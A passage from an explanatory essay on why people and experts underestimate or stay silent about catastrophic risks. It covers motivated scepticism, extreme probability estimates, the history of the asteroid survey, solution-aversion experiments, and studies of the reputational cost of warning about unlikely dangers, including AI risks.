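People may also weigh new evidence unevenly. Yudkowsky cites the psychologist Thomas Gilovich's suggestion that, when judging evidence, people ask whether they must accept an unwelcome conclusion but only whether they can accept a welcome one. Yudkowsky calls this motivated scepticism. His main evidence is two experiments in which the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge gave students arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action. By Yudkowsky's account, students spent more effort attacking the arguments they disagreed with and, when free to choose, looked for sources on their own side. After reading a balanced set of arguments, they held more extreme views than before. The effect was stronger in students who knew more about politics,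 since they had more counterarguments.

If this also applies to scientists, expertise may make a low prior harder to shift. But it would make a high prior equally hard to shift, because a researcher convinced that disaster is coming can pick apart reassuring studies in the same way. Yudkowsky warns that learning about biases can make people worse reasoners if they look for them only in their opponents, and he advises refuting a claim on the facts before diagnosing bias in the person who made it.

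Some extra scrutiny of alarming results is also justified. In the example of the officials, if the prior of 1 in 10,000 were correct, about 998 of every 1,000 positive results would be false alarms, so anyone with that prior should suspect the test before believing the result. The bias comes from checking alarming results carefully while accepting reassuring ones without checking them.

### Can anyone know that a risk is one in a billion?

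People who give extreme odds are wrong far more often than those odds imply. In a follow-up to the study of causes of death, participants stated how sure they were of each answer. When they gave odds of a million to one or more, they were right only 90% of the time. Experts can be overconfident too. Yudkowsky describes a study in which seven well-known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before the clay beneath it failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the ranges contained it.

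Yudkowsky concludes that when an expert says "a million to one" without data or a well-confirmed model, the real odds are probably more like 20 to 1. He admits that this conversion is inexact, and it can't work as a general rule. If scientists gave million-to-one odds against 100 unrelated predictions of doom, and each really had a 1 in 20 chance of being true, there would be a 99.4% chance that at least one was true. Some tiny probabilities are also reliable. Yudkowsky points out that lotteries would go out of business if nobody could correctly calculate a one-in-100-million chance.

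A very low risk estimate is only as trustworthy as the argument behind it. The formula from Ord and colleagues accounts for this with its second term, P(X | not A) × P(not A), which is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is unsound, multiplied by the probability that the argument is unsound. In their example, both probabilities are one in a thousand, which raises a report's estimate from one in a billion to about one in a million.

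Ord and colleagues estimate the chance that an argument is wrong by dividing it into a theory, a model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculations. All three can go wrong in serious work. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory left out radioactive heating, which nobody had discovered yet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory, but their model left out a reaction in lithium-7. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

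Ord and colleagues estimate how often calculations go wrong by looking at hospitals, where staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong even though lives depend on them. They think one error per thousand simple calculations is a reasonable estimate for risk analysts. Longer arguments are more likely to contain an error. An argument with 30 steps, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, has about a 0.3% chance of containing at least one.

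P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, is harder to set. Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea what value to give it. A critic could reasonably call any choice arbitrary, and the choice matters a great deal. Keep the report's one in a billion and the one-in-a-thousand chance of failure:

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument fails | Total probability |
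|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | about 2 in a billion |

The highest total is about 50,000 times the lowest. Someone who discards a worthless argument goes back to what they believed without it, so P(X | not A) is itself close to a prior, and the formula can't correct a low one. A person who is sure from the start that experiments don't destroy the world will choose something like the last row and conclude that the report was about right.

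The formula can still make analysts state a prior. Leaving out the second term sets it to zero, which is also a choice and usually harder to defend. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions that a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰, a figure that leaves practically no room for a mistake in the reasoning. Analysts can also work backwards from the stakes. Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from something that might kill all 6.5 billion people then alive. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, the chance of disaster given that failure, P(X | not A), must be below 0.15%, and anyone who wants to go ahead should explain why it is.

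Independent arguments are a better solution where they exist. If two unrelated arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, both fail only one time in a million. If the chance of catastrophe when both fail is one in a thousand, the second term falls to one in a billion. Few arguments are fully independent, but this approach can justify a very low estimate.

Ord and colleagues also answer two broader objections. The first is that their reasoning might seem to forbid everything, since nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. They reply that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to be disastrous, so the two possibilities cancel out. The second is that their own argument may be flawed. Even if there is a 90% chance that it is flawed and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the remaining 10% raises the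 estimate to about one in ten million.

### Asteroids: from dismissal to survey

Asteroid research is a useful case because astronomers eventually ran the test. They found the first asteroid that crosses the Earth's orbit in 1932, and by the 1940s they could roughly estimate how often such asteroids hit the Earth. Over the next few decades, several eminent scientists wrote about the damage a large one would do, and some proposed that impacts had caused mass extinctions. Other scientists mostly ignored them, according to *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1998) by the planetary scientist Clark Chapman, who took part in many of the later events. In the late 1960s, an engineering class at MIT worked out how to stop an asteroid from hitting the Earth, but this didn't lead to any action either.

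Opinion began to change in 1980, when Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues argued that an asteroid about 10 km wide had struck 65 million years ago and killed off the dinosaurs. They had found a layer rich in iridium, a metal scarce in the Earth's crust, in rocks at Gubbio in Italy. The crater turned out to be at Chicxulub in Mexico. Oil geologists had noticed an anomaly there in the 1950s, but most geologists recognised its importance only after a paper in 1991. The delay suggests that evidence can be overlooked for decades when few people expect to find it.

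In 1981 NASA held a workshop at Snowmass, Colorado, on the present-day danger from asteroid impacts. Chapman, who was there, recalls that its estimates did not differ fundamentally from those of the 1940s and 1950s. So the early specialists had not underestimated the risk, and the neglect came from everyone who could have used their figures but didn't. NASA never released the workshop's report. Chapman interviewed those involved and concluded that the chairman, Eugene Shoemaker, had been too busy to finish it. Some people had suspected that the agency was nervous about the report's discussion of using nuclear explosives against asteroids.

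Other obstacles look more like resistance to the subject. In 1988 the organisers of a conference on impacts and extinctions rejected a summary by Chapman and the astronomer David Morrison on the present-day hazard, partly because they feared it would distort discussion of the distant past. After an appeal, the two men were given space for a poster but no talk. *Science* later declined to send their paper to reviewers, and *Nature* published it in 1994. Journals turn down most papers, so this alone proves little, and Chapman is not a neutral source on his own rejections.

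Chapman also describes a "giggle factor", the ridicule of anyone who raised the subject in public. When Vice President Dan Quayle expressed concern about asteroids, columnists and humorists made fun of him. Part of the ridicule was a reasonable reaction to some weapons scientists who wanted to use missile-defence technology against asteroids. The physicist Edward Teller proposed practising on a real one with a bomb. The scientists' case relied partly on an analysis claiming great danger from very small objects, which in fact burn up harmlessly in the atmosphere.

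Meanwhile, Congress had asked NASA to study the problem, and a committee under Morrison completed NASA's *The Spaceguard Survey* in 1992. The committee estimated that finding nearly all the large asteroids would take more than a century at the existing rate. Six new telescopes, costing about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run, could find over 90% of those wider than 1 km within two decades. An impact by an asteroid 1–2 km wide or larger could throw up enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide. The committee also predicted that the vast majority of newly found objects would pose no near-term danger.

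NASA printed few copies of the report and issued no press release. Chapman says a senior official preferred basic science and saw the search as competition for it, so low priors were not the only obstacle. Interest grew in July 1994, when fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and left dark marks as large as Earth. In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids wider than 1 km within ten years.

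Astronomers knew of 18 near-Earth asteroids at the time of the Snowmass workshop and nearly 2,670 by February 2004, as Chapman (2004) reports in *The hazard of near-Earth asteroid impacts on earth*. By then they had found nearly 60% of an estimated 1,100 wider than 1 km. None of the asteroids they had found threatened to hit the Earth in the next several centuries, according to Morrison (2005) in *Defending the Earth Against Asteroids*. He considered the catalogue complete for asteroids of about 5 km, roughly the size that might cause a mass extinction, though a large comet could still arrive unexpectedly. The survey lowered the estimated chance of an impact in the coming century because only undiscovered objects could still come as a surprise, but it did not change how often asteroids hit the Earth on average.

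### When the low prior is right

A sceptic who had dismissed the danger in 1992 could fairly cite these results. Sceptics were also right about the individual scares. In March 1998, astronomers announced that a mile-wide asteroid called 1997 XF11 might hit the Earth in 2028, and many people thought the chance was above 0.1%. A correction the next day put it at zero. An astronomer had made a similar mistake about a comet in 1992. Chapman wrote in a 2004 review that the impact "events" people are most likely to face are exaggerated or mistaken predictions. Anyone who starts with a low prior and waits for the correction will nearly always turn out to be right about such announcements.

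But the people who wanted the survey had also expected to find nothing. Morrison estimates that impacts large enough to cause a global disaster happen once or twice per million years, or about a 1 or 2 in 10,000 chance per century. The two sides could agree on that figure and still disagree about whether it justified a search. The survey cost NASA about $3 million a year, less than the expected yearly losses from impacts in the United States alone, and Morrison reports that people in the field had come to regard it as a "no brainer". Finding no dangerous asteroid doesn't show that the sceptics were right to oppose the search, just as finding one would not have shown that their prior was too low.

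The sceptic has a stronger reply for catastrophes other than asteroid impacts. Asteroids move predictably, so a few telescopes can mostly settle whether one will hit Earth, and astronomers were asking for very little, unlike climate campaigners. No comparable instrument can show whether a future pathogen or machine will kill billions. People also use low priors to ration their attention, which usually works, because anyone who investigated each of the countless conceivable disasters would have no time or money for the likely ones.

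Philosophers call an extreme version of this worry "Pascal's mugging". If tiny probabilities count, anyone can demand action by describing a big enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers that the problem doesn't arise for AI, because people worried about AI give probabilities that are far from tiny. It adds that decision-makers often have to rely on rough and disputed expert judgements, since doing nothing is also a choice. The second point is sound, but the first won't persuade someone with a very low prior, because they doubt those probabilities.

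## How the presence or absence of a solution affects belief in a problem

How people think about a danger can depend on whether it has a remedy and whether they like that remedy. If they dislike the proposed remedy, they may start to doubt the problem, which psychologists call solution aversion. If there is no remedy, they may prefer not to think about the problem. People who already have a remedy, or would like to build one, may pay more attention to the problem it would solve. Solution aversion lowers a person's estimate of a risk, whereas a missing or attractive remedy mainly affects which risks people look at. A specialist might therefore neglect a hazard that nobody can prevent and still estimate it fairly when asked.

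### Doubting a problem because of its remedy

*Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) reports four studies, three on Republicans' scepticism about environmental science and one on crime. Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* describes three experiments, with 120 to 188 participants each, on climate change, air pollution and crime. In the climate experiment, Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, then evaluated a policy response that emphasised either regulation, such as a carbon tax, or the free market, for example through new green technology. Among Republicans, 22% of those who read about regulation thought temperatures would rise at least that much, compared with 55% of those who read about the free market. Democrats' answers did not depend on which version they read.

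The crime experiment reversed the political sides. Participants considered violent home break-ins alongside a proposal for either looser or tighter gun laws. Supporters of gun control were more likely to play down the frequency of break-ins when the proposal was to loosen gun laws.

The 33-point gap among Republicans is large, but the experiments were small. If 30 Republicans read each version, which is plausible for samples of this size, the margin of error would be about 23 points in either direction. The gap also doesn't show whether the regulation text lowered belief or the free-market text raised it, and only the first would be solution aversion in the strict sense.

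Participants may also have been judging the source of the forecast. A Republican who sees a forecast next to a carbon tax might suspect that people who wanted the tax produced the forecast. Some scientists have given grounds for this suspicion. Physics Today's *Journalists examine the “solution aversion” response to climate science* (2014) quotes the *New York Times* columnist Andrew Revkin complaining that campaigners and some climate scientists mixed climate science with energy policies they had already chosen, sometimes in the same sentence.

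Disliking a remedy is a poor reason to lower an estimate of the risk. Someone who thinks only regulation can limit warming, and expects governments to reject it, should if anything expect more warming.

### Later tests of solution aversion

*Not My Pandemic* (2021) tested the idea on COVID-19 with 438 Americans. In September 2020 they watched a one-minute video that stressed either government rules or market competition as the way to control the disease. Both videos ended with expert forecasts that 280,000 Americans would have died by the end of the year if people followed public health guidelines, and 480,000 if they didn't. Participants then gave their own estimates for both cases. Conservatives were more likely to play down the risk after the video about government rules, while liberals' estimates did not differ significantly between the videos.

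This was only a partial replication, because the expected pattern appeared in just two of four comparisons. The researchers looked separately at participants' ideology and their support for free markets. Ideology changed the effect of the videos only when people followed the guidelines, and support for free markets changed it only when they didn't. A study by Graham Dixon and colleagues, discussed on the podcast of the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, also found that highlighting free-market solutions made conservatives more accepting of climate change.

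Zhou (2016) got a much less encouraging result from 478 Republicans and Republican-leaning independents. Participants in eight groups read a paragraph linking climate change to free markets, national security, poverty or natural disasters. Zhou attributed each paragraph to a fictional Republican or Democratic politician. A ninth group, the control, read a single sentence asking them to think of climate change as a political issue. All eight messages, including those about free markets, left people more opposed to government action and less willing to act themselves than the control group. The effects were two to three times as large among people very interested in politics.

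Zhou measured support for action rather than belief in a forecast, so his experiment doesn't directly contradict Campbell and Kay's. Every message he tested also ended with a call for public action, so even the free-market version may have kept part of the remedy that Republicans disliked. Still, his experiment is evidence against the hope that a remedy more appealing to Republicans would settle the political dispute. According to Physics Today, the *Washington Post* writer Chris Mooney had already warned readers not to conclude from Campbell and Kay's work that it would.

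There is a similar dispute about geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate to offset warming. The psychologist Dan Kahan and four colleagues ran an experiment with 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England. They reported that hearing about geoengineering as a supplement to emission cuts reduced polarisation over climate science. Skuce (2015), in *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization*, argues that the experiment did not show this.

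### Twelve dollars to visit a café

Better evidence comes from a field experiment that had little to do with party politics. In *Motivated Risk Assessments*, Islam (2021) randomly assigned young adults in southern Sweden a $2 or $12 voucher for a local café during the COVID-19 pandemic. The larger voucher made it more expensive to stay away from cafés as a precaution, without making cafés any safer.

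People with the $12 voucher were 40 percentage points more likely to use it than people with the $2 voucher were to use theirs. They also lowered their rating of the risk of visiting a café, while the $2 group raised theirs as infections in the region rose. By the end, the two groups' ratings differed by about 0.24 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, about 60% of the $2 group would have rated the risk higher than the average person in the $12 group did. This is a modest effect, but the vouchers differed by only $10.

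Islam surveyed people just before they used the voucher and found that their estimates had already fallen. This helps rule out the innocent explanation that they visited a café, found it nearly empty and sensibly lowered their estimates. They also had not looked for more information about the virus. Giving some participants facts about long-term illness and the danger to older people did not seem to counteract the voucher's effect.

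People with the larger voucher also remembered their original estimates as lower than they had been. If researchers misremember in the same way, asking them whether an inconvenient remedy has influenced their judgement will not reveal much. Recording their estimates before anyone proposes a remedy would be better.

A demanding response doesn't always have this effect. *Physical health mindsets and information avoidance* describes two studies in which some participants learned that a high-risk result would require further tests with a doctor. This generally did not make people avoid learning their risk, although earlier research suggested it would. About one participant in six gave a wrong answer to a question about these instructions, which weakens the result. Avoiding information is also different from disbelieving it, so people might do one without the other.

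### Avoiding problems without a remedy

*Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance* (Offer, Oglanova and colleagues, 2025) defines such avoidance as preventing or delaying getting health information. In a well-known example, many people at high risk of Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder with no cure, decline a genetic test that can show whether they will develop it. Oster and colleagues, whose work Islam cites, argue that people avoid the test to keep an optimistic view of their health.

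*Participant Preferences for the Provision of Registration Trials Results* reports a small survey of patients in clinical trials. Of 36 patients with cancers or neurological diseases, which the researchers classed as difficult to treat, 23 (64%) wanted to know which treatment the trial had assigned them, compared with 20 of 21 patients (95%) with other illnesses. The two groups may have differed in many ways besides their chances of a cure.

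Research on frightening messages comes closer to testing how the lack of a solution affects belief. *Can the partisan divide in climate change attitudes be bridged* (Rode and Ditto, 2021) reviews many experiments on climate messages. It cites a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of earlier studies, which found that fear does change attitudes, especially when the message also tells people what they can do. An influential 2011 paper by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer found a stronger effect among people who firmly believe that the world is just. Dire messages about climate change reduced their scepticism if the messages included a solution, but increased it if they did not. However, in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021), including Feinberg, wrote that the original studies were too small to be reliable. They proposed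 replications with 6,860 participants in total.

The other results are mixed. Rode and Ditto describe an experiment in which an optimistic message made people more hopeful but also made climate change seem less risky, and they conclude that no emotional approach clearly works for everyone. If good news about a remedy can make a problem look smaller, a missing remedy might sometimes make it look larger. Anthropocene Magazine's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024) reports on a study of 59,000 people around the world, in which messages about dire effects raised willingness to share climate information on social media by 12%, more than any other messages did. People trying to avoid a frightening subject would presumably not share posts about it. But the same messages reduced support for climate policy among sceptics.

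The case that people avoid bad news is strongest for their own medical results, where the news is personal and often certain, and weaker for a danger that everyone shares.

### Do researchers and officials react in the same way?

The experiments all tested members of the public, and the survey questioned patients. No specialists were asked to estimate a hazard in their own field, so the results can only suggest what researchers and officials might do.

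Knowing more about a subject doesn't seem to protect people from biased reasoning. In Zhou's experiment, the messages backfired most among people who followed politics closely, which fits Taber and Lodge's results with politically knowledgeable students. Specialists, however, have different incentives. A patient gains little from confirming that a disease is incurable, but a scientist can make a research topic of a danger with no known remedy. The lack of a remedy could therefore attract ambitious researchers rather than repel them.

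Experts occasionally show hints of avoidance. The senior AI researcher who told Nathan and Hyams that he would rather not think about policy said one reason was that he found it distressing. But he was one person in fifteen interviews, and he was talking about policy rather than the size of any risk.

### Why asteroids got a hearing

A comparison of asteroids with climate change is more directly about experts. Mark Boslough, a physicist, and Alan Harris, who estimates deaths from asteroid impacts, presented it on a poster at a scientific meeting in 2008. According to Scientific American's *Competing Catastrophes*, they called the asteroid threat minuscule by comparison, at least a thousand times smaller. Yet they thought asteroid specialists had been much more successful than climate researchers at explaining their worst cases to policymakers, the media and the public.

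Such comparisons use figures of 150,000 deaths a year from climate change and 91 from asteroids, a ratio of about 1,600. Harris began with an impact that kills a billion people about once in a million years, which averages 1,000 deaths a year. Astronomers had by then found the objects responsible for about 90% of that risk and established that none would hit in the next century or so, which left around 100 deaths a year. But the asteroid specialists had won support for their search before it ruled out most of the risk. With the earlier figure of 1,000 asteroid deaths a year, the ratio is only 150.

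The climate figure is a World Health Organization estimate of deaths around the year 2000 from malaria, malnutrition, diarrhoea and flooding. It includes no global catastrophe, whereas about half the deaths in the asteroid figure come from impacts large enough to cause one. So the comparison can show how little yearly deaths have to do with public attention, but not which danger is more likely to cause a global disaster.

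Having a solution available may explain part of the asteroid specialists' success. They could ask for telescopes, and if they found an asteroid early enough, engineers might deflect it. But the MIT class's earlier plan for stopping an asteroid had led to no action, which counts against this explanation. Cost is at least as good an explanation. The search was cheap, threatened no industry and required nothing of voters, whereas cutting emissions affects most of the economy. Asteroid impacts are also easy to picture, and people had seen a comet strike Jupiter in 1994. A single case can't show how much each of these factors contributed.

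Proposed remedies influenced the debate among the asteroid specialists. The weapons scientists exaggerated the danger from small objects when they argued for missile-defence technology. The appeal of that remedy seems to have drawn them to the problem, although their argument doesn't prove their motive. The ridicule they provoked is closer to solution aversion, the tendency to doubt a problem because one dislikes the proposed solution.

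Boslough later tried to include climate change in a National Research Council report on asteroids, written by 42 scientists. One table compared expected yearly deaths from asteroids with those from sharks, earthquakes, malaria, tobacco and other causes. The steering committee left climate change out, partly because it thought no reliable estimate existed. Panel member Michael A'Hearn told Scientific American that he didn't think his colleagues disbelieved in human-caused climate change, but that they had worried about it becoming a "distraction". Boslough argued in a minority appendix that the political controversy was no reason to remove data, and that the asteroid figure was at least as uncertain as the climate one.

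A controversial remedy may have helped make climate change an awkward subject for the panel. But the committee's chairman, Irwin Shapiro, said his own concern was mixing actual statistics with figures based on shaky assumptions. Neither explanation amounts to solution aversion, because in both the experts left out a figure without doubting that the problem was real.

### Low priority and low probability

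It can be perfectly sensible to study solvable problems first. Suppose two hazards would do equal harm, and a funder has enough money for one programme:

| | Hazard A | Hazard B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance this century | 10% | 0.1% |
| Share of the risk the programme would remove | 0.1% | 50% |
| Reduction in the chance of catastrophe | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

The funder should choose B, even though A is 100 times as likely, because the same money prevents five times as much expected harm. The choice depends on how much the programme would achieve as well as on how likely the hazard is, so nobody can infer the hazard's probability from it.

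A person with one parent who has Huntington's disease has a 50% chance of inheriting it. Declining the test may be reasonable if the result wouldn't change their plans, but declining doesn't lower the chance, and they would be mistaken to start thinking of it as 5%.

A remedy can justify lowering the estimated probability of a catastrophe if people are likely to use it. For example, a vaccine that governments will distribute makes a deadly epidemic less likely. The lack of a remedy is no reason to lower the estimate, and it makes the catastrophe more likely than it would be if a good remedy existed.

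Putting solvable problems first also works only if researchers know which problems are solvable. A hazard may seem hopeless because nobody has spent much time looking for a remedy, and giving it a low priority makes it less likely that anyone will. Even if prevention is impossible, an estimate of the hazard's likelihood may be useful. Nobody can stop a large volcanic eruption, but governments can use its likelihood to decide how much food to store.

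Readers can easily mistake a research priority for a forecast. The IPCC focused on 1.5 °C of warming because of political targets, which were a good reason to study that outcome but not evidence that it would happen.

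## The reputational cost of warning about unlikely events

Researchers who conclude that a hazard matters still have to decide whether to say so in public. Someone who correctly warns of a 5% danger will see nothing happen 19 times out of 20, and each time the people who paid for precautions may feel they wasted their money. An expert who expects this reaction has a reason to keep quiet even when the warning is justified.

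### When a warning pays

Suppose a disaster has probability p and would cause a loss L, and a remedy costing C would prevent all of it. Society gains from buying the remedy when the expected loss, pL, is greater than the cost, which means when

p > C / L.

The warner's reputation follows a different rule. If the disaster happens, the warner gets some amount of credit, K, for having foreseen it. If it doesn't, the warner gets some amount of blame, B. Someone who cared only about reputation would gain on average by warning when pK > (1 − p)B, which means when

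p > B / (B + K).

If a virus would do $1 trillion of damage and a $10 billion vaccine programme would prevent it, the programme is worth funding when the probability of an outbreak is above 1%. But if people blame a false alarm as much as they credit a correct warning, the warner benefits from speaking up only when the probability is above 50%. Between 1% and 50%, society would benefit from a warning, but the warner does better by staying silent. At 5%, the programme would prevent an average of $50 billion in damage for its $10 billion, but the warner would be blamed 19 times as often as credited. For the two thresholds to match, people would have to give 99 times as much credit for a correct warning as blame for a false alarm.

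Even a correct warning can earn little credit. Unlike a vaccine that stops an outbreak, a warning that prevents a pandemic by persuading a laboratory to cancel a dangerous experiment has no visible benefit, and the person who gave it may look like an alarmist. If this happened with half of all real dangers, and the blame for seeming alarmist equaled the credit for being proved right, even someone certain of a danger would on average gain no reputation by warning about it.

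Some of the blame also comes before anyone knows the outcome. Price (2022) argues in *Risk and Scientific Reputation* that new technological risks are rare and leave little data, so anyone who raises one has to speculate. Colleagues may then disapprove of that person both for predicting doom and for holding unconventional views. Price, a philosopher, illustrates the problem with cold fusion, the disputed claim that nuclear fusion can occur near room temperature. The "giggle factor" around asteroids harmed reputations in the same way, since the ridicule came long before any survey could show who was right. *Big Bang, Low Bar* adds that people whose budgets or interests would suffer from a warning have reasons to attack the character of whoever gives it.

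### Public and anonymous warnings

The model describes a pressure towards silence, but it doesn't predict that everyone will give in, because most people care about more than their reputations. Caviola and colleagues measured this pressure in ten studies with 5,342 participants. They released the results as a working paper in 2024, and Caviola's publication list still named no journal for it in May 2026.

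In the first study, 397 Americans imagined being experts on biological risks who believed that a new virus had a 5% chance of emerging within three years. Without a vaccine, the virus would kill millions of people and do billions of dollars of economic damage. The participants could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine that would prevent all the harm. Half of them learned that their names would be public if they gave the warning, and the other half learned that they would remain anonymous.

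On a scale from 1 to 7, the average likelihood of warning was 4.56 in the public group and 5.25 in the anonymous group. The public group was also more concerned about blame (4.12 versus 2.90). The difference in willingness to warn is modest, about a ninth of the scale's range, and even the public group's average was above the midpoint. People who cared only about reputation, and expected equal blame and credit, would have stayed silent at a 5% probability.

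The next study tested whether the problem is specific to unlikely events. Caviola and colleagues asked 539 Americans to imagine they were about to warn of a terrible storm. For some, the storm had a 1% chance of killing 100 million people, and for others it had a 99% chance of killing one million. The expected death tolls are almost the same, at 1 million and 990,000. The warning would carry the participant's name unless they gave up a quarter of their monthly income to make it anonymous. Participants warning of the unlikely storm were more willing to pay (3.67 against 3.24) and more afraid of blame (4.39 against 3.65).

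To keep the expected deaths equal, the researchers had to raise the death toll as they lowered the probability. A warning about a storm that kills 100 million people sounds much stranger than one about a storm that kills a million, so some of the extra fear may come from the size of the disaster. The study therefore can't show how much of the fear is due to low probability alone, though this hardly matters in practice for catastrophic risks, which are usually both unlikely and enormous.

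In a translated version, 381 Chinese participants were more willing than the Americans to pay for anonymity, whichever storm they read about. They were also particularly concerned about blame. Caviola and colleagues suggest that China's more collectivist culture might explain the difference, though they say this needs more research.

### Local officials and AI researchers

Two of the studies questioned people who might actually have to give such warnings. In one, 498 elected local policymakers in the United States imagined that they alone knew of a threat to their municipality's revenue, either a 1% chance of losing $100 million or a 99% chance of losing $1 million. In the scenario, they would alert the public in a newspaper article and could sign it or stay anonymous.

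The policymakers leaned further towards anonymity when the loss was unlikely. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average answer was 3.87 for the unlikely loss and 4.14 for the likely one, so higher numbers must mean a stronger preference for signing. If so, the typical policymaker preferred to sign in both cases, only slightly less when the loss was unlikely. Elected officials may have been unusually keen to sign because a newspaper article also gives them publicity.

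The other study asked 500 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences to imagine warning society and the government about two risks from advanced AI over the next five years. One risk was unlikely but severe, and the other was likely but only moderately severe. The study asked the researchers to assume that both were equally important to prepare for. They worried more about being criticized for warning of the unlikely risk (3.56) than of the likely one (2.96).

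That is direct evidence that some specialists worry about their reputations, which the studies of solution aversion lacked. It isn't evidence that AI researchers lower the probabilities they state, or that any of them has withheld a warning. Surveys of researchers' beliefs measure something different, and a researcher who fears criticism may still answer them honestly.

Participants in all these studies answered questions about imaginary situations, in which people are often braver or more cautious than they are in real life. The infectious-disease specialists who refused to let David Manheim quote them showed the same reluctance in a real situation, but they were a single small group. *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain 'Danger' in network experiments* comes closer to measuring behaviour. Players had to decide whether to stay or leave when a disaster might be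 coming, and could send signals to their neighbours. They spread safe signals more than danger signals, which made the whole group more inclined to stay.

However, fear of blame was not the main explanation. Selfish and risk-seeking players were more likely to send safe signals, and other players seem to have treated no news as good news and passed it on. Some may have hesitated to warn others for fear of causing anxiety. So a group can give too few warnings even when nobody is protecting a reputation.

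### The first person to warn

In another study, Caviola and colleagues found that people are much more willing to warn of an unlikely disaster if others have already done so, because they won't have to take the blame alone. The researchers then used a simulation to show how one warning could set off a cascade of others.

Ten scientists might all think a danger deserves a public warning but differ in how many others must speak before they will. If the first will speak regardless, the second once one other person has, the third once two others have, and so on, all ten end up speaking. If the first scientist takes a job elsewhere, nobody speaks. If the first stays but the second decides to wait for two others, only the first speaks. The scientists' beliefs are the same in all three cases, but anyone who judged how worried they were by counting public warnings could count ten, none or one.

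Differences of opinion about how likely a danger is can help a warning get started. Someone who thinks the danger is very likely has less reason to fear being wrong, and by speaking first can make it safer for more moderate colleagues to speak. Open letters with many signatures spare anyone from having to go first, since everyone signs at about the same time.

The same process can spread a mistaken alarm. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 2007) describes how a perceived danger can seem more and more plausible as people talk about it. Some people join in because they are persuaded by others' apparent beliefs, and some to protect their reputations. Once most of a field has endorsed a warning, it may be the sceptics who keep quiet. The number of people warning is then higher than the number who privately believe the warning, whereas before the cascade it was lower.

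### How people judge a false alarm

People often judge a warning by whether the danger appeared rather than by the information available when it was given. This outcome bias gives those who warn about unlikely events a reason to fear blame. A bet that pays $10 if a die shows four and costs $1 otherwise is a good one, gaining 83 cents on average, but it loses five times out of six and may look foolish each time. Caviola and colleagues found that people consider a decision to warn less justifiable when the danger doesn't appear. Judges and lawyers showed this bias too, although their work often requires them to decide whether someone acted reasonably given what was known at the time.

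Some loss of trust after a false alarm is reasonable, and Bayes' rule shows how much. Suppose a listener thinks a warner is equally likely to be accurate or an alarmist. The warner announces a 5% chance of disaster, which is the true chance if the warner is accurate, while the true chance is 0.1% if the warner is an alarmist. After one such warning with no disaster, the listener's confidence that the warner is accurate should fall from 50% to about 49%. After 20 unrelated warnings with no disasters, it should be about 27%. If the warner had instead announced a 95% chance, and the true chance with an alarmist were still 0.1%, a single false alarm should cut that confidence from 50% to about 5%.

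A false alarm should damage someone's reputation only slightly if they said the danger was unlikely, but badly if they said it was nearly certain. People who hear only that there was a warning and nothing happened can't tell these cases apart.

In a study of why people follow official guidance despite false alarms, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn found that people were more likely to trust and obey warnings of snowstorms and icy roads that included a probability, according to Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). Weather is an easy case, though, because people receive many forecasts and soon find out whether each was right. Nobody can compile a similar record for warnings about engineered pandemics.

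False alarms also do other kinds of harm. In Carnation, Washington, a town below a dam owned by the city of Seattle, the dam's alarm had malfunctioned six times by August 2023. The town declared a state of emergency. Its mayor, Jim Ribail, said that many residents still had post-traumatic stress from the first event, Nautilus reports. But Ribail also told Seattle's council that the dam put everyone's lives and property at risk, so he evidently still thought the danger was real. A faulty siren also differs from an expert's mistaken judgement, since people can blame the equipment and go on believing the engineers.

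People may initially believe a warning more readily than good news, even if the warning later damages its author's reputation. In an experiment in *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs*, about 200 people rated statements about hazards as more believable than statements about benefits (4.74 against 4.34). The difference remained whichever single statement the researchers removed.

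Trust can also fail without any false alarm. Colo and Pommey (2026) analyse a game in which many people contribute to a shared harm, such as pollution, and an expert who cares about everyone's welfare knows how bad the harm will be but can't prove it. When the group is large, the expert usually fails to convey this information. This is probably because each person ignores the damage they do to others, so the expert wants them to cut back more than they would choose to and has a motive to exaggerate. Listeners who recognise this motive discount the expert's warnings. An honest warning then has little effect, which gives an expert who is already worried about blame even less reason to speak.

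### Anonymity, evidence and numbers

Anonymity is the remedy with the most direct support, because it raised willingness to warn in the first study. In the model, an anonymous warner gets neither blame nor credit, so they are motivated only by concern for other people and would use society's threshold of 1%. But Caviola and colleagues assured both groups that decision-makers would take their warnings seriously, which set aside the most obvious drawback of anonymity, that nobody can check who is speaking or how often they have been wrong. Anonymity also protects people who exaggerate. An institution could partly solve these problems by confirming an expert's qualifications without revealing their name, but the study didn't test this.

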